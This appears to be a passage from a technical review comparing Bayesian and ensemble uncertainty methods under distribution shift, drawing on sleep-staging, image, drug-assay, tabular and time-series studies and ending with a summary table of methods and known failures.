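Spindle was the best at recognising shifted recordings, and it also classified them well, agreeing with the human scorers about as closely as the U-Sleep ensemble did. However, its log predictive density on the shifted recordings was −0.676, far worse than that of any method in the previous table. Spindle is therefore a good choice for alerting a laboratory to unfamiliar equipment, but unsuitable if the laboratory intends to act on the probabilities.

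U-Sleep's AUROC of 0.44 for artefacts is below chance, so the single network tended to be more certain about windows with artefacts than about clean ones. The deep ensemble only raised the AUROC to chance.

No method reliably improved the detection of disagreement between scorers. Splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts did not consistently help either. Scorers probably disagree when the signal is ambiguous, and a larger set of networks adds no information about that ambiguity. One person labelled all the source recordings, so the networks also had no examples of disagreement to learn from.

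Referring the most uncertain windows to a human worked better, but the results again depended on the architecture. MultiSWA lowered the AURC from 0.054 to 0.028 with U-Sleep but left it at 0.055 with CNN-GRU. The deep ensemble lowered it with both architectures.

### Local posteriors inside an ensemble

MultiSWAG ranked first, which suggests that a deep ensemble benefits from a local posterior around each of its networks. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using five combinations of data set and network. They trained each combination 30 times and combined the trained networks into ensembles of 2 to 20. They added a local posterior to each member by SWAG, by last-layer Laplace, or by a more flexible version of Laplace whose posterior need not be normal. The table shows two of the options on CIFAR-100 test images without shift.

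| Networks | Log density, plain | Log density, with SWAG | ECE, plain | ECE, with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 10 | −0.770 | −0.782 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

SWAG clearly improves a single network but slightly harms ensembles of five or more, seemingly because it leaves them underconfident. A single network with SWAG is right 74.4% of the time and has an ECE of 0.020, so its average confidence is at most 76.4%. An ensemble of twenty such networks is right 79.4% of the time, but averaging can't raise their confidence, so it stays at least three percentage points below their accuracy. Networks without SWAG start out overconfident, so averaging reduces their overconfidence before it makes them underconfident.

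Regression has a similar problem. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, replacing one plain network with an ensemble of twenty cut the average error from 8.9 to 5.5 and improved log predictive density, but the calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.134. Each network learns a variance that matches its own errors. The ensemble's errors are smaller, but its variance combines those learned variances with the networks' disagreement, so its intervals become too wide.

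Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the CIFAR results. Drawing more than 200 posterior samples made no difference, and weights fitted on validation data were almost exactly equal across members. But shrinking all the local posteriors by a common factor improved log predictive density in nearly every case.

Networks are usually more overconfident under domain shift, so a method that lowers confidence has more to correct. The sleep study allows a direct check, because MultiSWA and MultiSWAG use the same averaged networks and differ only in the local spread that MultiSWAG adds. On ordinary recordings, adding the spread did not change log predictive density with U-Sleep and lowered it by 0.003 with CNN-GRU. On the shifted cohorts, it raised log predictive density by 0.004 and 0.030, respectively.

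That gain still doesn't show that local posteriors are better than plain ensembles. With CNN-GRU, replacing each network with its averaged version had lowered the log predictive density on shifted data from −0.347 to −0.382, and adding the spread recovered most of that loss. Jordahn and colleagues found that local posteriors made large ensembles slightly better at detecting images from other data sets, but made their predictions on ordinary images worse. They used shifted data only to test detection, so their results don't show whether predictions on shifted inputs improve.

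### Drug assays over time

Ensembles gained more under shift than without it in the sleep study, but drug-discovery data gave nearly the opposite result. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, used a company's internal records of 15 laboratory tests, or assays. They divided each assay's compounds by date into five periods, trained models on the first one, two or three periods, tuned them on the next, and tested them on the one after that. The split follows the actual order of the measurements, so the shift is real rather than simulated.

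Seven of the fifteen assays each came from a project seeking compounds that act on one protein. The other eight measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity. The project assays shifted more, both in the chemical structures tested and in the share of compounds with the desired property, because chemists move from one family of molecules to another as a project goes on.

Friesacher and colleagues compared a single network, an ensemble of 25 networks, MC dropout with 400 passes, a mean-field Bayesian network and a random forest. They ran each method ten times and counted it among the best if its results did not differ significantly from the leader's. On the general assays, the ensemble was among the best for calibration error in 13 of 24 settings, compared with 5 for the single network. On the project assays, where the shift was larger, both were among the best for log loss in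 13 of 21 settings. They conclude that a single network may be the sensible choice under large shifts, given the computation an ensemble requires.

The count slightly understates the ensemble's advantage. Averaging the members' probabilities can never give a worse log loss than the average of their individual log losses, so a tie means the gain was too small to detect in ten repetitions. The count also leaves out how much results vary between runs. On one project assay, the single network had an AUROC of 0.586 for activity with a standard deviation of 0.065 across runs, and the ensemble had 0.614 with a standard deviation of 0.006. These results count as a tie under the test, but a chemist who trains one network might get 0.52 or 0.65.

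Still, the gains on the project assays were small, and label shift is a plausible reason. As with the pneumonia detector, if the share of active compounds rises from 30% to 60%, a prediction of 50% should become 78%. All 25 networks learned from the old compounds, so none would make this correction. Friesacher and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their data can't isolate its effect, because the project assays also had larger shifts in structure and mostly fewer compounds.

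The mean-field network gave the most erratic results. In the setting with the most training data, it had the best AUROC for metabolic stability, 0.745 against 0.716 for the ensemble. For solubility, it scored 0.511 against the ensemble's 0.792, and on one project assay it scored 0.289, so it usually ranked active compounds below inactive ones. The team fixed the variance of the network's prior instead of tuning it, and such failures may depend on that choice.

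Recalibration on the most recent data before the test period improved the ensemble on eight of the 15 assays. It helped less the further the test compounds were from the calibration compounds, in line with the 2019 result for images. A method's past performance was also a poor predictor of its later performance. For log loss, only three of the seven project assays had a method that stayed among the best in all three settings.

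### One method on images, tables and time series

Two evaluations of BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, contradict each other. Zamyatin and colleagues followed the 2019 design, using 18-layer image networks. In the table below, the first three results columns are for CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption level, and the last gives the AUROC for recognising images of house numbers as unfamiliar.

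| Method | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8 | 2.55 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 57.8 | 2.05 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7 | 2.36 | 0.308 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5 | 1.68 | 0.206 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble behaves much like the single network here. The deep ensemble is the best calibrated, but corruption raised its ECE about 30-fold from 0.007 on clean images. If nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence is about 78%, compared with an accuracy of 57.5%.

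Blørstad and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. To create shift in the tabular data, they moved cases with extreme values of two important features from the training set to the test set. On Californian housing data, the typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.54 for both the single network and MC dropout, but only to about 0.18 for both kinds of ensemble.

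Yet the single network had the best calibration scores on the shifted housing data, even though its errors were three times as large as the ensembles'. These scores compare how often intervals contain the true value with how often they should, and a miss counts the same however large it is. About half of the test cases were not extreme, and on these every method's intervals were too wide. The ensembles' extra variance probably made theirs even wider, which would worsen their scores.

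The time series needed no artificial shift because the test period followed the training period. BatchEnsemble had the lowest error and the best log loss on both American electricity production and Melbourne temperatures. For the temperatures, the single network's most certain forecasts were its least accurate, so acting only on those would have been worse than acting on all of them.

Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks make it hard for BatchEnsemble's members to differ because these networks apply the same weights across an image. They admit that this doesn't explain why Zamyatin's team also found nearly identical members in an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits. Network size may also matter. On one of the tabular data sets, the single network had 4,610 weights and the BatchEnsemble version had 7,584, so the members' own vectors made up about 39% of the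 total. In a layer with a million shared weights, the vectors for four members would make up less than 1%.

### Large pretrained models

Every network in these five comparisons started from random weights. Most are tiny by current standards, and some of those for tabular data have fewer than 2,000 weights. People who use large language models usually start from one pretrained network and adjust it, so these results apply only partly to their work.

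Jordahn and colleagues' sentiment test is the only one that involves language. It uses a small four-layer version of the language model BERT, which the team did not pretrain because of the computation required. Combining twenty of these networks improved log predictive density from −0.412 to −0.388, or about 6%, compared with 26% on CIFAR-100. Ensembles of networks with MC dropout did slightly better, at −0.381. Jordahn and colleagues attribute this to stronger regularisation during training.

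Low-rank adapters are a common way to adjust a large model. They keep a weight matrix W fixed and learn a correction AB, where A has few columns and B has few rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. A Bayesian adapter has a posterior over only the adapter weights, so its predictions don't include uncertainty about W. Last-layer Laplace also covers only some of a model's weights, and it had no effect in the sleep study. A Bayesian adapter could have a larger effect, because adapters act at many layers and fine-tuning sets are often small enough to leave a wide posterior.

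Ensembles of fine-tuned copies may gain less than the sleep ensemble did, because the copies share a starting point, while the sleep ensemble's ten networks each learned their own features.

### Methods that use target inputs

None of the five comparisons includes transductive dropout or any other method that regularises a posterior with target data. Evidence for methods that use target inputs therefore comes mainly from the papers that proposed them, as the prostate cancer comparison does. The five comparisons also leave out distance-aware networks, although Gillis and Trappenberg rate several such networks among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

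The sleep cohorts would suit a direct test. Each new laboratory has plenty of unlabelled recordings, and human scores are available to check the predictions. A fair baseline would also let the ensemble use the unlabelled recordings in some simple way, such as recomputing its normalisation statistics if it has any. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, that step alone accounted for most of BACS's improvement.

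In the table below, "trainings" means full training runs, and natural shift excludes artificially corrupted images and constructed splits.

| Method | Needs target inputs | Trainings | Evidence under natural shift | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | 1 | Small gains on sleep data | Applies one correction to every input |
| Last-layer Laplace | No | 1 | No change on sleep data | Ignores doubt about learned features |
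| MC dropout | No | 1 | Close to a single network on drug assays | Intervals often too narrow far from the source |
| Mean-field inference | No | 1 | Moderate gains on sleep data, erratic on drug assays | Sometimes ranks worse than chance |
| SWAG | No | 1, then extra steps | Consistent gains on sleep data | Stays in one basin |
| Deep ensemble | No | 5 to 25 | Best average log density on sleep data, little gain on the most shifted drug assays | Members can share an error and agree on it |
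| MultiSWAG | No | 10, then extra steps | Best average rank on sleep data | Can make large ensembles underconfident without shift |
| BatchEnsemble | No | 1 | Matches or beats deep ensembles on two time series | Members nearly identical on images |
| SNGP and DUE | No | 1 | None in these comparisons | Unfamiliar inputs can share features with familiar ones |
| Function-space prior | No, but needs unlabelled context points | 1 | Lower error on later molecules, mixed results on retina scans | Depends heavily on the context points |
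| Adaptive prior (VIDS) | Only the new input itself | 1, plus a second network | None | Barely changes a confident wrong prediction |
| Transductive dropout | Yes | 1, with two networks together | Better ranking of errors in one transfer between countries | Size of intervals is arbitrary |
| BACS | Yes | 10, then adaptation | Better accuracy but worse ECE on drawings and sculptures | Can collapse to one class |
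| Weighted conformal prediction | Yes | 1, plus a density-ratio estimate | Near the intended coverage on average at new camera sites | Infinite intervals under large shifts |
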